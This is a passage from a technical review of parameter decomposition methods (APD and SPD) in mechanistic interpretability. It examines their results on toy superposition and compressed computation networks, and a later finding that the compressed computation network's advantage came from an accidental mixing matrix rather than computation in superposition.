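The test is also easier than it sounds. The features are in superposition in the narrow layer that $W$ writes to, but each has its own coordinate in the input that $W$ reads from, so a correct decomposition only has to read one coordinate at a time. In *paper stochastic parameter decomposition*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, a commenter argued that SPD can do little more than this, and that it either finds such a basis on the larger side of the matrix or leaves the whole linear map in one piece. The reply, evidently from one of SPD's developers, disputed the claim in general but conceded that no toy model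 in the paper directly shows SPD doing more.

### Does an identity matrix split?

Bushnaq and colleagues then made the test harder by inserting an identity matrix $I$, which passes its input on unchanged, into the middle of the network:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top I\, W x + b)$$

The insertion gives the method another matrix to decompose without changing what the network computes. The aim was to test for feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary breaks one unit into finer ones with no natural stopping point.

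Braun and colleagues had argued that transcoders are prone to this even when the layer they replace is a plain linear map. A transcoder is trained to predict the layer's output with few active units, and nothing ties those units to the layer's weights. Suppose the layer just passes on a vector that represents one of many animals. A few units could transmit it, but most of them would be active on every input. A larger transcoder can have a unit that is active only on dogs, and a still larger one can have a unit for each breed. Each increase in size can make the units sparser or the prediction more accurate, although the layer treats all animals alike.

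Parameter decomposition cannot do this so freely, because its components have to add up to the original weights. In the pentagon, each feature has a rank-one matrix, $w_i w_i^\top$, that reads along the feature's column and writes the same column back, passing that feature on at full strength. But the five matrices add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so they are not a valid decomposition of it. Scaling each one by 0.4 corrects the sum, but then feature 1's matrix transmits only 40 percent of feature 1, and the other four have to supply the rest.

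Five rank-one matrices that each pass on one direction unchanged cannot sum to the two-dimensional identity. The diagonal entries of each such matrix add up to 1, so those of their sum add up to 5, while those of the identity add up to 2. The smallest faithful split uses two rank-one matrices, and the network needs both on nearly every input with an active feature.

The expected total is therefore $5 + 2 = 7$ subcomponents for the smaller network and $40 + 10 = 50$ for the larger one. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD found exactly this many subcomponents of non-negligible size in each. For the columns of $W$, the direction score was 1.000 in both networks, and the size score was 0.992 in the smaller network and 1.031 in the larger. The larger network's matched columns were thus 3 percent too long on average, so either other subcomponents must have subtracted the excess or the sum was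 slightly off.

The scores do not cover the identity matrix, because infinitely many pairs of rank-one matrices sum to a two-dimensional identity and no pair is more correct than another. For that matrix, the evidence is the number of subcomponents and the fact that they sum to $I$. APD failed to find the expected mechanisms in these networks, which Bushnaq and colleagues call "unmanageably difficult" for it, but they give no scores for the failure and do not isolate its cause.

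This result supports the argument about feature splitting in a simple case, where SPD left its spare subcomponents unused. Varying the number of subcomponents over a wide range would have tested the argument more directly, since feature splitting concerns what happens as the dictionary grows.

Whether the identity should stay whole is also disputed. The commenter in *paper stochastic parameter decomposition* held that if five features in superposition pass through an identity or a rotation, the important information is in five rank-one maps, one per feature. The commenter also expected the components of a network in superposition to add up to more than its weights, as the five matrices above do, because several computations share those weights. The reply was that splitting a linear map is undesirable when the network applies it to everything without treating any feature differently, and that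 in the developers' theory of circuits in superposition, the circuits' weights do sum to the network's weights.

The reply seems right if a mechanism is a step in the network's computation, since passing five features through one identity matrix is a single step. Someone who wants to know how each feature travels through the network would prefer five parts. The expected count of seven therefore follows from SPD's definition of a mechanism. Finding seven confirms that SPD's training reaches the solution its losses favour, but doesn't show which definition is better. Lee Sharkey, who helped develop both methods, said in *41*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), that he had not decided whether a toy model has a true decomposition because its designer built it that way, or whether the designer's account is just the shortest of several valid ones.

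### Tuning towards a known answer

Sharkey was frank about how his team chose APD's $k$, the average number of components active per input. Because they knew the true mechanisms of their toy models, he told Filan, they could search for values of $k$ that produced them. The settings that worked differed between the two networks:

| Setting | 5 features in 2 dimensions | 40 features in 10 dimensions |
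|---|---|---|
| APD: $k$ | 0.211 | 1 |
| APD: weights of faithfulness, minimality and simplicity | 1, 1, 0.7 | 1, 10, 20 |
| APD: exponent in the simplicity loss | 1 | 0.9 |
| SPD: weight of the importance penalty ($\beta_3$) | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| SPD: exponent in the importance penalty | 1 | 2 |

The data alone would not have been enough to predict these values of $k$. The average number of active features is 0.25 in the smaller network and 2 in the larger one, but the successful $k$ was somewhat below that average in the first and half of it in the second. Weak features may explain part of the gap. In the pentagon, a feature with a strength below about 0.3 is too weak to overcome the bias, so its output is zero with or without its column.

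The match is still informative despite the search. A handful of settings cannot encode the directions of 40 columns in ten dimensions, so APD must have got those from the target's weights. But the weights can be split in many ways, and the settings help determine which split APD returns. Because the researchers kept the settings that gave the expected picture, the match shows that APD can return the columns, but not that someone who had never seen the answer would have chosen those settings or recognised the columns as the right result among the alternatives.

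Bushnaq and colleagues write that APD recovers the mechanisms only for a very narrow range of settings, and that it is most sensitive to $k$. Braun and colleagues found that the weights of the losses mattered more than $k$, and that learning rate, batch size and number of steps mattered little. They also had less trouble with larger toy models than with small ones. Neither paper reports what fraction of the settings tried gave the right answer for the toy model of superposition, so it is hard to say how narrow the working range was.

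The same gap weakens the claim that SPD needs less tuning, which rests mainly on its developers' experience. Their list of settings provides some independent support. They used identical settings for the plain network and the version with an identity matrix, at both sizes, so the added matrix required no separate adjustment. Bushnaq and colleagues also report that the results on the plain networks hold across random seeds, and the standard deviations of SPD's scores are 0.010 or less. In their deeper networks, with two or three hidden layers, the outcome depended on the seed.

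Grouping the subcomponents by eye also relies on knowing the answer, but this matters little here. In the plain network, each mechanism is a single rank-one matrix, so it needs no grouping. The two subcomponents of the inserted identity matrix are active on nearly all the same inputs, so it is easy to see that they belong together.

On a network with unknown mechanisms, a researcher would need other ways to choose the settings, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest some checks. The sum of all subcomponents should perform as well as the original network. Ablating the supposedly unneeded subcomponents should cause no more error than interference could plausibly explain. On most inputs, at least some importances should reach 1, since otherwise the penalty on importance is probably too strong. These checks can expose a bad decomposition, but several decompositions might pass them all.

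## What does it find in networks with more functions to compute than neurons?

In the pentagon network, each mechanism has its own column of the weight matrix. To also test mechanisms that share neurons, Braun and colleagues used the compressed computation network, which has 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions. APD and SPD divide the weights leading into the neurons in the same way, but they divide the weights leading out in incompatible ways.

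### A hundred functions on fifty neurons

The network has 100 inputs. Each is zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1, so on average one input is nonzero. The correct output for input $x_i$ is $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$, which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones unchanged.

A fixed matrix $W_E$ gives each input a random direction of length 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. From there, $W_{\text{in}}$ feeds the 50 neurons, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes their results back into the same space. A residual connection carries the original vector past the neurons and adds it to what they write. The transpose of $W_E$ then reads off the 100 outputs:

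$$\hat y = W_E^\top\big(W_E\,x + W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}W_E\,x)\big)$$

The residual connection already supplies $x_i$, so the neurons only have to add the ReLU. The trained network approximates all 100 outputs about equally well, but none exactly. When one input is 1, its output is about 1.6 rather than 2. The neurons could instead compute the ReLU perfectly for 50 inputs, with one neuron each, and ignore the other 50, but this can give a larger squared error. Leaving out the ReLU for an input of 1 gives a squared error of 1, so ignoring half the inputs gives an average of 0.5. Falling short by 0.4 gives 0.16 for every input, plus the error from whatever the shared neurons wrongly add to the other 99 outputs. Braun and colleagues chose 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the one-neuron-per-input solution at that width, while narrower spaces brought more interference.

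Sharkey's team expected one mechanism per function, with each component containing the weights from one input to several neurons and from those neurons to the matching output. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey told Filan that the team could more or less define the minimal set of components because it had chosen so much about the data. The ground truth here therefore comes from the task, whereas the ground truth for the pentagon comes from the trained weights.

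### Which neurons serve which input

To compare components with the target network, Braun and colleagues measure each neuron's contribution to each input. They multiply how strongly the neuron reads input $i$ by how strongly it writes to output $i$:

$$\text{contribution}(i) = (W_E^\top W_{\text{out}})_{i,:} \odot (W_{\text{in}}W_E)_{:,i}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, giving 50 numbers, one per neuron. A neuron that reads input 7 with weight 0.8 and writes to output 7 with weight 0.3 contributes 0.24. When only input 7 is on, at full strength, the contributions of all neurons with positive reading weights add up to the ReLU part of output 7, about 0.6 in this network.

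The measure doesn't count a neuron's effects on the other outputs. Those effects are the interference, so a component can match every contribution for its own input and still reproduce the interference incorrectly.

Braun and colleagues gave APD 130 components because some "die" during training, so that no input activates them any more. For each of the 100 inputs, they found a component that used the same neurons as the target network, though with contributions that were somewhat too small. The agreement is partly due to the training, because in this experiment they also trained APD to match the activations of the 50 neurons.

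They then tested the components by ablation, removing half of them at random. In one version they spared the components for the active inputs, and in the other they always removed them. With only input 42 on, removing unrelated components barely changed the output over 10,000 random choices. On the training data, too, the error rose sharply only when the relevant components were among those removed.

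In both versions, however, the errors formed two clusters instead of one. Braun and colleagues traced this to components that partly served a second input. Removing such a component causes a large error only when its second input is active. *Attribution based parameter decomposition* names the top-k step as the suspected cause of this mixing.

The experiments with $k$ support that suspicion. In the main run, with $k = 1.28$, APD split some functions among several components. When Braun and colleagues allowed only one component on inputs with a single active feature, the error was large for a noticeable minority of features. Training with $k = 1$ reduced this splitting but increased the number of components that fully served two inputs.

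Braun and colleagues set $k$ to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more active features than slots. They mention batches of 256 when explaining this choice, but list a batch size of 2,048 in their settings. The average number of active features per input varies less between larger batches, so at 2,048 a $k$ of about 1.1 would make a shortage of slots just as unlikely while leaving fewer unused.

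### SPD's answer

Bushnaq and colleagues ran SPD on the same kind of network, dividing $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, twice the largest possible rank of that matrix. When a single input was active at strength 0.75, only the matching subcomponent had high causal importance. The neuron contributions closely matched those in the target network, although none of SPD's losses reward matching the neurons' activations.

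The count of 100 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix. SPD could have used fewer, but it had no spare subcomponents for splitting a mechanism further.

For $W_{\text{out}}$, SPD used 50 of the 100 available subcomponents, and many of them were active at once even when only one input was on. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from this that all 50 belong to a single rank-50 component, which transfers the neurons' combined result to the 1,000-dimensional space. The count alone is not evidence for this, since any rank-50 matrix needs at least 50 rank-one subcomponents.

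The result depends on $\beta_3$, the weight of the penalty on importance:

| $\beta_3$ | Input matrix | Output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Several subcomponents are important for the same input | Not the main problem |
| Intermediate | One subcomponent per input | 50 subcomponents, active together |
| Too high | Importances fall well below 1 | About one subcomponent per input, with small importances for other inputs |

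The intermediate value matches what Bushnaq and colleagues expected, but they also have other reasons to prefer it. A low value leaves more subcomponents active than necessary, and a high one increases the reconstruction error.

### Why the output matrix divides differently

APD had split $W_{\text{out}}$ into 100 pieces, roughly one per input. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that this was a mistake caused by a badly chosen $k$, and the arithmetic supports them. If $W_{\text{out}}$ is a single component, the network needs it whenever any input is active, which happens 63 percent of the time. $W_{\text{in}}$ adds one component per active input, so the network needs 1.63 components on average, more than either $k = 1$ or $k = 1.28$ allows. Braun and colleagues had derived $k$ by assuming one component per active input, so this choice favoured the answer they expected.

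But a larger $k$ might not have been enough, because the bit count behind both methods is also lower for APD's answer. With 10 bits to identify a component and 8 bits per rank, as in the earlier example, a component with rank one in each matrix takes 26 bits. SPD's answer needs two components with a total rank of 51, which takes 428 bits. The longer description is better only if the shorter one fails to reproduce the output.

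Whether it fails depends on the interference. When input 42 is on, the shared neurons also write small amounts to the other 99 outputs. In the pentagon network, a final ReLU removes much of this interference, but here no nonlinearity follows $W_{\text{out}}$, so the decomposition has to match these amounts too. A component that writes only to output 42 leaves them out, and reproducing them exactly takes every column of $W_{\text{out}}$ whose neuron fires.

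So the number of mechanisms in $W_{\text{out}}$ depends on how much error the researcher accepts. This would explain why SPD's result moves towards APD's when $\beta_3$ is high. Treating the matrix as one mechanism also assumes that most neurons fire whenever an input is active. If only a few did, dividing $W_{\text{out}}$ by neuron would again give 50 pieces, and the network would not need the pieces for silent neurons.

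Bushnaq and colleagues offer other evidence that SPD's decomposition is more accurate than APD's. None of its components partly serves a second input, and its neuron contributions are less shrunken and closer to the target's. But the comparison of contributions is uneven, because APD's reading and writing weights both come from a single component, while SPD's reading weights come from one subcomponent and its writing weights from the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$. If every component and subcomponent kept 90 percent of its proper size, APD's contributions would be 81 percent of the target's and SPD's would be 90 percent. This evidence supports SPD's division of $W_{\text{in}}$, but it cannot show whether $W_{\text{out}}$ should stay whole.

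In the LessWrong thread *paper stochastic parameter decomposition*, a commenter objected that SPD had revealed nothing about $W_{\text{out}}$, "the only interesting part" of the network. The commenter argued that reading 100 inputs from 1,000 dimensions is easy, because 100 linearly independent directions can always be read without interference. The commenter thought the hard part was getting 100 results out of 50 neurons, and so expected a separate part of $W_{\text{out}}$ for each result. SPD's developer replied that writing out each circuit's result separately would add a lot of noise, and that a network computing in superposition can usually do little better than apply $W_{\text{out}}$ as one linear map. If so, the correct decomposition leaves $W_{\text{out}}$ undivided.

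The developer also admitted making the same mistake as the commenter in earlier theoretical work, until the researcher Linda Linsefors pointed it out. This weakens another of Bushnaq and colleagues' arguments, that SPD's result fits a forthcoming theory of computation in superposition. They thank Linsefors for corrections that helped them interpret this network. If the theory helped them interpret the result, its agreement with the result is not independent confirmation.

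### Two and three layers

A network with one layer of neurons may also be a poor test of this theory. The post *circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math*, on how circuits can share neurons, calculates that the largest errors arise in the second layer and later, so a one-layer network has no need to suppress them.

Braun and colleagues built a deeper version with the same task and 100 inputs by dividing the 50 neurons between two successive layers of 25. Each function now uses neurons in both layers, so a method that handles one layer at a time would find only parts of it. APD was given 200 components and again produced ones that matched the individual functions, including neurons from both layers. But more of them served two inputs than in the one-layer network. Limiting each component to rank one in every matrix stopped components from fully serving two inputs and almost eliminated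 the splitting at $k = 1.28$. That limit also rules out SPD's answer, because a rank-one component cannot contain the whole of $W_{\text{out}}$.

SPD divided the two input matrices into subcomponents that each served one input, covering 100 functions. Bushnaq and colleagues interpreted the two output matrices as one component of rank 50 spanning both layers. They also trained a network with 102 inputs and three layers of 17 neurons each, and found 102 input components and one output component of rank 51. APD had struggled with networks of more than two layers. The input counts are more informative for these networks than for the one-layer network, because SPD had 400 subcomponents available per matrix in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer one.

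The claim that a single output component spans several layers is less well supported. Bushnaq and colleagues joined the pieces from the separate matrices because they were active on the same inputs, but two separate maps that the network always uses together would show the same pattern.

The results for the deeper networks depend on the random seed. In the two-layer network, the subcomponents' neuron contributions also tended to be slightly too large, which did not happen with one layer or three. Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain this flaw, but they suspect poor settings.

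### What was known about the network

Braun et al. and Bushnaq et al. both list compressed computation among the networks on which their methods found the known mechanisms, but they cannot both be right about $W_{\text{out}}$. Bushnaq et al. write that they were originally unsure what the mechanisms of $W_{\text{out}}$ were, and that SPD's result clearly favours a single one. The result is therefore evidence about the network, but they cannot also count it as recovering a mechanism that was already known.

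The case for $W_{\text{in}}$ is stronger, because two methods with different training procedures both found one piece per input. But both methods aim for faithfulness and minimality, so they could both be wrong in the same way. The task specifies 100 functions but not how the weights compute them. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) have since argued, in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, that the network probably does not compute in superposition.

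Braun and colleagues also tested APD on the hand-built, multilayer network that computes gated trigonometric functions. Its mechanisms are known with certainty, and each of its four functions has ten neurons of its own, so it avoids the difficulty of shared neurons. APD separated the functions approximately, but some components had weights that do not exist in the target, and some output weights ended up in the wrong component. Small changes to the settings caused large differences, and Braun and colleagues describe the run they show as cherry-picked. They suspect that hand-set weights are harder for APD than trained ones. Bushnaq and colleagues report no test of SPD on this network.

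## Was the assumed mechanism of the compressed computation network the true one?

The assumed mechanism was probably not the true one. The compressed computation network seemed to share 50 neurons among 100 ReLU functions because its error was lower than if it had used them to compute 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues traced this advantage to a second task accidentally included in the network's design. A later version without that task, trained with a different loss, appears to compute all 100 functions in superposition.

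### The accidental task

The residual connection was meant to supply the $x$ in the target $x + \text{ReLU}(x)$, but it does so only approximately. It contributes $W_E^\top W_E\,x$ to the output, where $W_E$ is the fixed matrix of random input directions. The diagonal entries of $W_E^\top W_E$ are 1. The others are overlaps between random directions, typically about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$ in size. When input 42 is on at full strength, the residual connection therefore also adds or subtracts about 0.03 at each of the other 99 outputs.

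The neurons have to make up the difference between the target and what the residual connection supplies:

$$x + \text{ReLU}(x) - W_E^\top W_E\,x = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = I - W_E^\top W_E.$$

Bhagat and colleagues call $M$ the mixing matrix because it mixes the other inputs into each output's target. They removed the embedding and the residual connection and trained a plain one-layer network to output $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$. When they computed $M$ from a random embedding, this network reproduced the original results. This setup also let them change $M$ without changing anything else.

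### Why mixing lowers the loss

The network's loss is the squared error per active input, summed over all outputs. Suppose 50 neurons each compute one ReLU perfectly and the network ignores the other 50 inputs. Since an active input is uniform between −1 and 1, ignoring it costs on average

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\text{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6} \approx 0.1667.$$

The loss is this large on half the inputs and zero on the other half, so it averages 0.0833. Bhagat and colleagues call this average the naive loss. The trained network reaches a loss of about 0.06.

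It seems odd that an extra task should help. A short calculation shows why it does. Set $M$ to zero and switch on one input $i$ at a positive strength $x$. The network has no biases, so its outputs are simply $x$ times column $i$ of some 100 × 100 matrix $A$. Everything passes through 50 neurons, which limits the rank of $A$ to 50. The perfect $A$ would be the identity matrix, but no matrix of rank 50 can come closer to it than

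$$\sum_{i,j}(A_{ij} - I_{ij})^2 = 50.$$

The naive solution already achieves this, with an error of 1 for each of the 50 ignored inputs. So when only one input is on, no arrangement of 50 neurons can get below 0.0833. Sharing neurons doesn't help. If every output were half its proper size, the shortfall would add 0.25 to the error for each input, and interference at the other 99 outputs would add at least another 0.25.

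With mixing, the ideal matrix for positive inputs is $I + M$ instead of $I$. It scales different directions by factors from about 0.27 to 1.53, so fifty neurons can handle the 50 directions with the largest factors and omit the rest. For 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, omitting the 50 weakest adds about 29 to the total error, compared with 50 without mixing. If the neurons are inactive for negative inputs, where the target is $Mx$ alone, that adds about 10 more. The total of 39 corresponds to a loss of 0.065, close to what the trained network achieves. This is a rough estimate, because a ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activation and so may not represent the best 50 directions exactly, while neurons that are active on negative inputs could reduce the error there.

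The 0.0833 figure is also a little unfair to the naive solution. In the original network, a solution with one neuron per input would leave the mixing uncorrected and have a loss of about 0.116. Bhagat and colleagues used 0.0833 only as a reference line and did not adjust it for this.

### Changing the mixing matrix

When Bhagat and colleagues trained the simplified network with $M = 0$, it no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. The advantage returned when they replaced $M$ with random numbers unrelated to any embedding, and a random symmetric matrix reproduced the original results almost exactly. They also varied the typical size of the entries from 0 to 0.08. The loss fell as the entries grew to about 0.03 and rose again when they were much larger. The embedding in the original network has entries of about 0.03, so its width happened to give roughly the most helpful amount of mixing.

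The original interpretation could still hold if mixing merely helped training find a good solution that then worked without it. To check this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on clean targets. The loss immediately returned to the naive level.

These results show that the advantage comes from mixing, but they are weaker evidence about whether the network computes in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues reason that a network computing in superposition should still beat the naive loss when $M = 0$. The calculation above shows that no 50-neuron network can do that under squared error when one input is on at a time, whatever its internal mechanism. (Bhagat and colleagues report that networks trained on such inputs behave much like those trained on the original data.) So failing the test doesn't distinguish a network that computes in superposition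 from one that doesn't.

The trained weights are more informative. The neurons' read and write directions lie mostly in the space spanned by the 50 strongest directions of $I + M$, as the calculation predicts. Bhagat and colleagues also multiplied the two weight matrices, leaving out the ReLU, and found that the product preserves roughly the first 50 directions and strongly weakens the rest. Its entries correlate strongly with those of $M$. If the network had learned 100 separate ReLU functions, there would be no reason for its weights to follow an accidental property of the embedding.

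### What the mixing explanation leaves out

Bhagat and colleagues tried to build the solution by hand. They used semi-non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate $M$ by a product of two matrices, one of which has no negative entries, and took that one as the input weights. This choice suits a layer of ReLUs, and the trained input weights are mostly non-negative too.

The hand-built network beat the naive loss over a range of mixing strengths, and its loss rose and fell with mixing strength in much the same way as the trained network's. But it never reached as low a loss as the trained network, and its weights were less sparse, so the trained network has some structure that the factorisation misses. Bhagat and colleagues say they have not fully reverse-engineered the trained network, which is one reason for the "probably" in their title.

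The trained network responds to all 100 inputs, with about 60 to 70 percent of the correct ReLU output. Someone who counts any rough approximation could reasonably say that it computes 100 functions badly. Even under that definition, the network is a poor test case, because much of what its weights do is fit the mixing matrix.

The solution also depends on how sparse the inputs are in training. When each input is active at most about 5 percent of the time, training gives the shared solution. At 20 percent or more, it tends to give half the inputs a neuron each and add a constant offset to the outputs for the others, which imitates a bias. A hand-coded network of this kind matched or beat the trained ones on dense inputs without mixing.

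### A loss that rewards sharing

Stefan Heimersheim, who worked on both APD and the re-analysis, then looked for a version of the network that really shares its neurons among the functions. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that the target is exactly $\text{ReLU}(x)$. They kept 100 inputs and 50 neurons and made each input active 2 percent of the time. With squared error, the network still learned only half the functions. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

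The same limit on rank explains the difference. Suppose each output has a fraction $a$ of its correct size when its own input is on. A matrix of rank 50 with $a$ everywhere on its diagonal must have interference in each column whose squares add up, on average, to at least $a^2$. In the best case this interference is spread evenly over the 99 other outputs. The error for an input of 1 is then

$$(1-a)^2 + a^2 \quad\text{(squared)} \qquad\text{or}\qquad (1-a)^4 + \frac{a^4}{99} \quad\text{(fourth power)}.$$

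| Loss | Best value of $a$ | Lowest error with even sharing | Error of the naive solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fourth power | 0.82 | 0.006 | 0.5 |

Under squared error, sharing at best matches the naive solution. The fourth power penalizes a few large errors far more than many small ones, so sharing gives a much lower loss. The trained network's outputs are about 0.81 of their correct size, almost exactly the value the calculation gives. The naive solution's loss is about 28 times the trained network's, which is a large gap but smaller than the one in the table. The calculation assumes perfectly even interference and one active input, whereas the trained network has two active inputs on average.

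Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly over the features, as the fourth power does. They measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by its mean. This ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046 for every exponent above 2 that they tried, compared with 0.999 for squared error, and it barely changed with the random seed.

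### A code of five to seven neurons

In the new network, the input weights fall into two clearly separate groups. Most are slightly negative, around −0.02, and a minority are large and positive, around 0.34. The neurons with large weights for a feature make up what Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each codeword has five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to ten to twelve codewords.

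When a feature is on at full strength, its codeword neurons each have an activation of about 0.34. The other neurons receive a small negative number, which the ReLU sets to zero. A negative input reverses the signs, so the codeword neurons output zero and the others receive only about 0.02. The network's output is then close to zero, as the task requires.

The output weights identify the feature from the neurons that fired. They are almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. The cosine similarity between the output weights and this pseudoinverse, each flattened into a vector, is 0.996. Since most codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse is roughly a scaled transpose, and each feature's output depends mainly on the neurons in its own codeword. Some of the signal also leaks to features that share one of those neurons. The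 network reduces this leakage by making all its outputs somewhat too small.

To test the code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activations that feature $i$ produces on its codeword, moved them to the codeword of feature $j$, and ran the output layer. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, output $j$ was the largest. The network therefore identifies a feature by the set of neurons that fire, and the exact sizes of their activations matter little.

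They then replaced all 10,000 weights with a description that has only three adjustable numbers. Let $C$ be a table with a 1 wherever a neuron belongs to a feature's codeword and a 0 elsewhere. The replacement weights are

$$W_{\text{in}} = a\,C + b\,(1 - C), \qquad W_{\text{out}} = c\,W_{\text{in}}^{+},$$

where $W_{\text{in}}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse and $a$ now stands for the weight inside a codeword, $b$ for the weight outside it and $c$ for the scale of the output. With the best values of these three numbers, the loss was about 1.13 times that of the trained network. A random network's loss was about 56 times as high.

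Besides the three numbers, the description includes the 5,000 entries of the table $C$, but many different tables would work, provided their codewords overlap little and evenly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a table with five neurons per feature and as little overlap between codewords as they could arrange, and it gave a loss of 1.12 times the trained network's. Tables that also had five neurons per feature, but without the reduction in overlap, gave 1.67 to 1.90 times the trained network's loss.

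Some of the remaining gap comes from differences among the large weights. Letting every input weight vary, while keeping a pseudoinverse for the output, reduced the loss to 1.05 times the original. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim do not know what explains the rest.

The solution persists when the random embedding is restored without the residual connection. With a 1,000-dimensional embedding, all the main measurements stayed the same, and the swap test succeeded in 99.9 percent of cases. In a network ten times larger, with 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, the error was again spread fairly evenly. This larger network was checked only for its error, not for codewords.

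### What theory predicts

Theorists had proposed codes like this one before anyone found them in the compressed computation task. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that computes "A and B are both on" for every pair of $m$ on-off inputs. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes $\text{ReLU}(x_A + x_B - 1)$. For 1,000 inputs this takes 499,500 neurons. The paper's alternative is the construction described earlier, in which each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs. It works if only a few inputs are on at once.

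Errors arise when a third active input is connected to some of the neurons used for a pair, but averaging over enough neurons makes these errors small. The required width then grows only as a power of $\log m$ when each input has its own coordinate, and roughly as $\sqrt{m}$ when the inputs are in superposition.

Hänni and colleagues count a function as computed only if a linear readout is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the right answer for every feature on every allowed input, which limits the worst error. Squared error allows a network to compute half its functions perfectly and fail completely on the rest, which may be why it led experimenters to the wrong kind of network. Fourth-power error is closer to a limit on the worst error.

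They also prove that one can read all the pairs from the neurons of a sufficiently wide layer even when its weights are random and untrained. So finding a readout for a function does not show that the network uses that function. For a test network, we need evidence about what the trained weights do, such as the result of the codeword swap.

In a deep network, small errors can build up from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that correct them, and can then run a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ on layers of width $d$. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, instead remove the errors completely at each stage and reach a circuit width close to $d^2$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, a width of 1,000 would allow about 32,000 functions by the first method and a million by the second, which is close to the theoretical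 maximum. One of their techniques routes the inputs for each output to its own set of neurons, which overlaps with other outputs' sets. They report that follow-up work found this arrangement in small trained networks.

These results concern very wide layers, so we can't infer from them whether 50 neurons are enough for 100 functions. They also concern on-off features, while the compressed computation network handles continuous ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call the match with the sparse codes of Hänni and colleagues suggestive rather than exact.

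Training does not always produce sparse codes either. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained small networks with a limited number of neurons on the pairs task itself, and describes the resulting circuits as dense. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* likewise reports that the learned network differs from the theoretical construction in important ways. A tester who assumed that a network trained on that task had learned the theoretical construction would repeat the mistake made with the original compressed computation network.

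A second trained network does use a binary code. Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a one-layer network to take a weighted mixture of a few tokens from a large vocabulary and output equal probabilities for those tokens and zero for all others. Training assigned each token a sparse set of positions. This resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that stores an item by marking several positions in a list and treats an item as present if all its positions are marked. Stored items are always found, but an item that was never stored is sometimes treated as present because other items have marked all its positions.

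The trained network made the same kind of mistake. It gave a wrong token a high probability when the positions of the correct tokens together covered all of that token's positions, and a much lower one when they missed a single position. The pattern of large input weights also matched the pattern of large output weights perfectly. Gibson could not fully explain why the probabilities of the correct tokens were so nearly equal. Unlike the ReLU task, this one only requires the network to identify the active tokens, so it can ignore their strengths. Since two different tasks produced such similar codes, the codewords are less likely to be a quirk of one training set-up.

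### What remains of the earlier recoveries

APD and SPD both divided the original network's input matrix into one piece per input. This still describes the weights correctly, because when only input 42 is on, only its piece contributes to what the neurons receive, whatever they go on to compute. But the same is true of almost any network with separate, sparse inputs, so the methods would probably have returned 100 pieces whether or not the network computed in superposition. Dividing the matrix along its 50 strongest directions would give fewer pieces, but most inputs would need many of them, which both methods penalise. The experiment therefore shows that APD and SPD can find the input matrix's sparse parts, but not that each part computes one ReLU function.

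Measuring how well the neuron contributions of the pieces agree with those of the target network could not have revealed the problem. That measure leaves out the paths from each input to the other outputs, and all the mixing is on those paths because the diagonal of $M$ is zero.

For the output matrix, the re-analysis supports SPD's answer over APD's. Some of the apparent interference from the shared neurons is useful because it corrects leaks in the residual connection, and a piece that wrote only to its own output would lose these corrections. If each piece instead wrote the whole pattern that its input produces across all 100 outputs, the pieces would not add up to the matrix, for the same reason that the identity matrix in the pentagon network could not be split into five. A hundred rank-one pieces that each pass on one pattern at full strength require 100 units of transmission in total,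 but a layer of 50 neurons can provide only 50, so each piece could have, on average, only half its proper strength.

SPD avoids this by leaving the output matrix whole. But Bushnaq and colleagues also argued that this result fits a theory of computation in superposition, and that argument fails if the network does not compute in superposition. The same doubt applies to the two- and three-layer versions, since they have the same kind of embedding and residual connection, although Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the one-layer network.

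The new network would be a better test. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they will use it to test APD and SPD, but their July 2026 paper reports no such test. The version with the random embedding is harder, because in the simpler version each input already has its own coordinate. A method should find 100 pieces in the input matrix, each feeding the five to seven neurons of one codeword.

The output matrix could distinguish a correct decomposition from a merely plausible one. A single positive input activates only about 5.5 of the 50 neurons, and removing the output weights of the inactive neurons doesn't change the result. Splitting the matrix by neuron would therefore take about 99 bits per input by the earlier count, compared with 410 for one component of rank 50. If SPD again returned 50 components that are all active together, it would have missed the sparser decomposition.

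## Which known circuits can parameter decomposition fail to separate?

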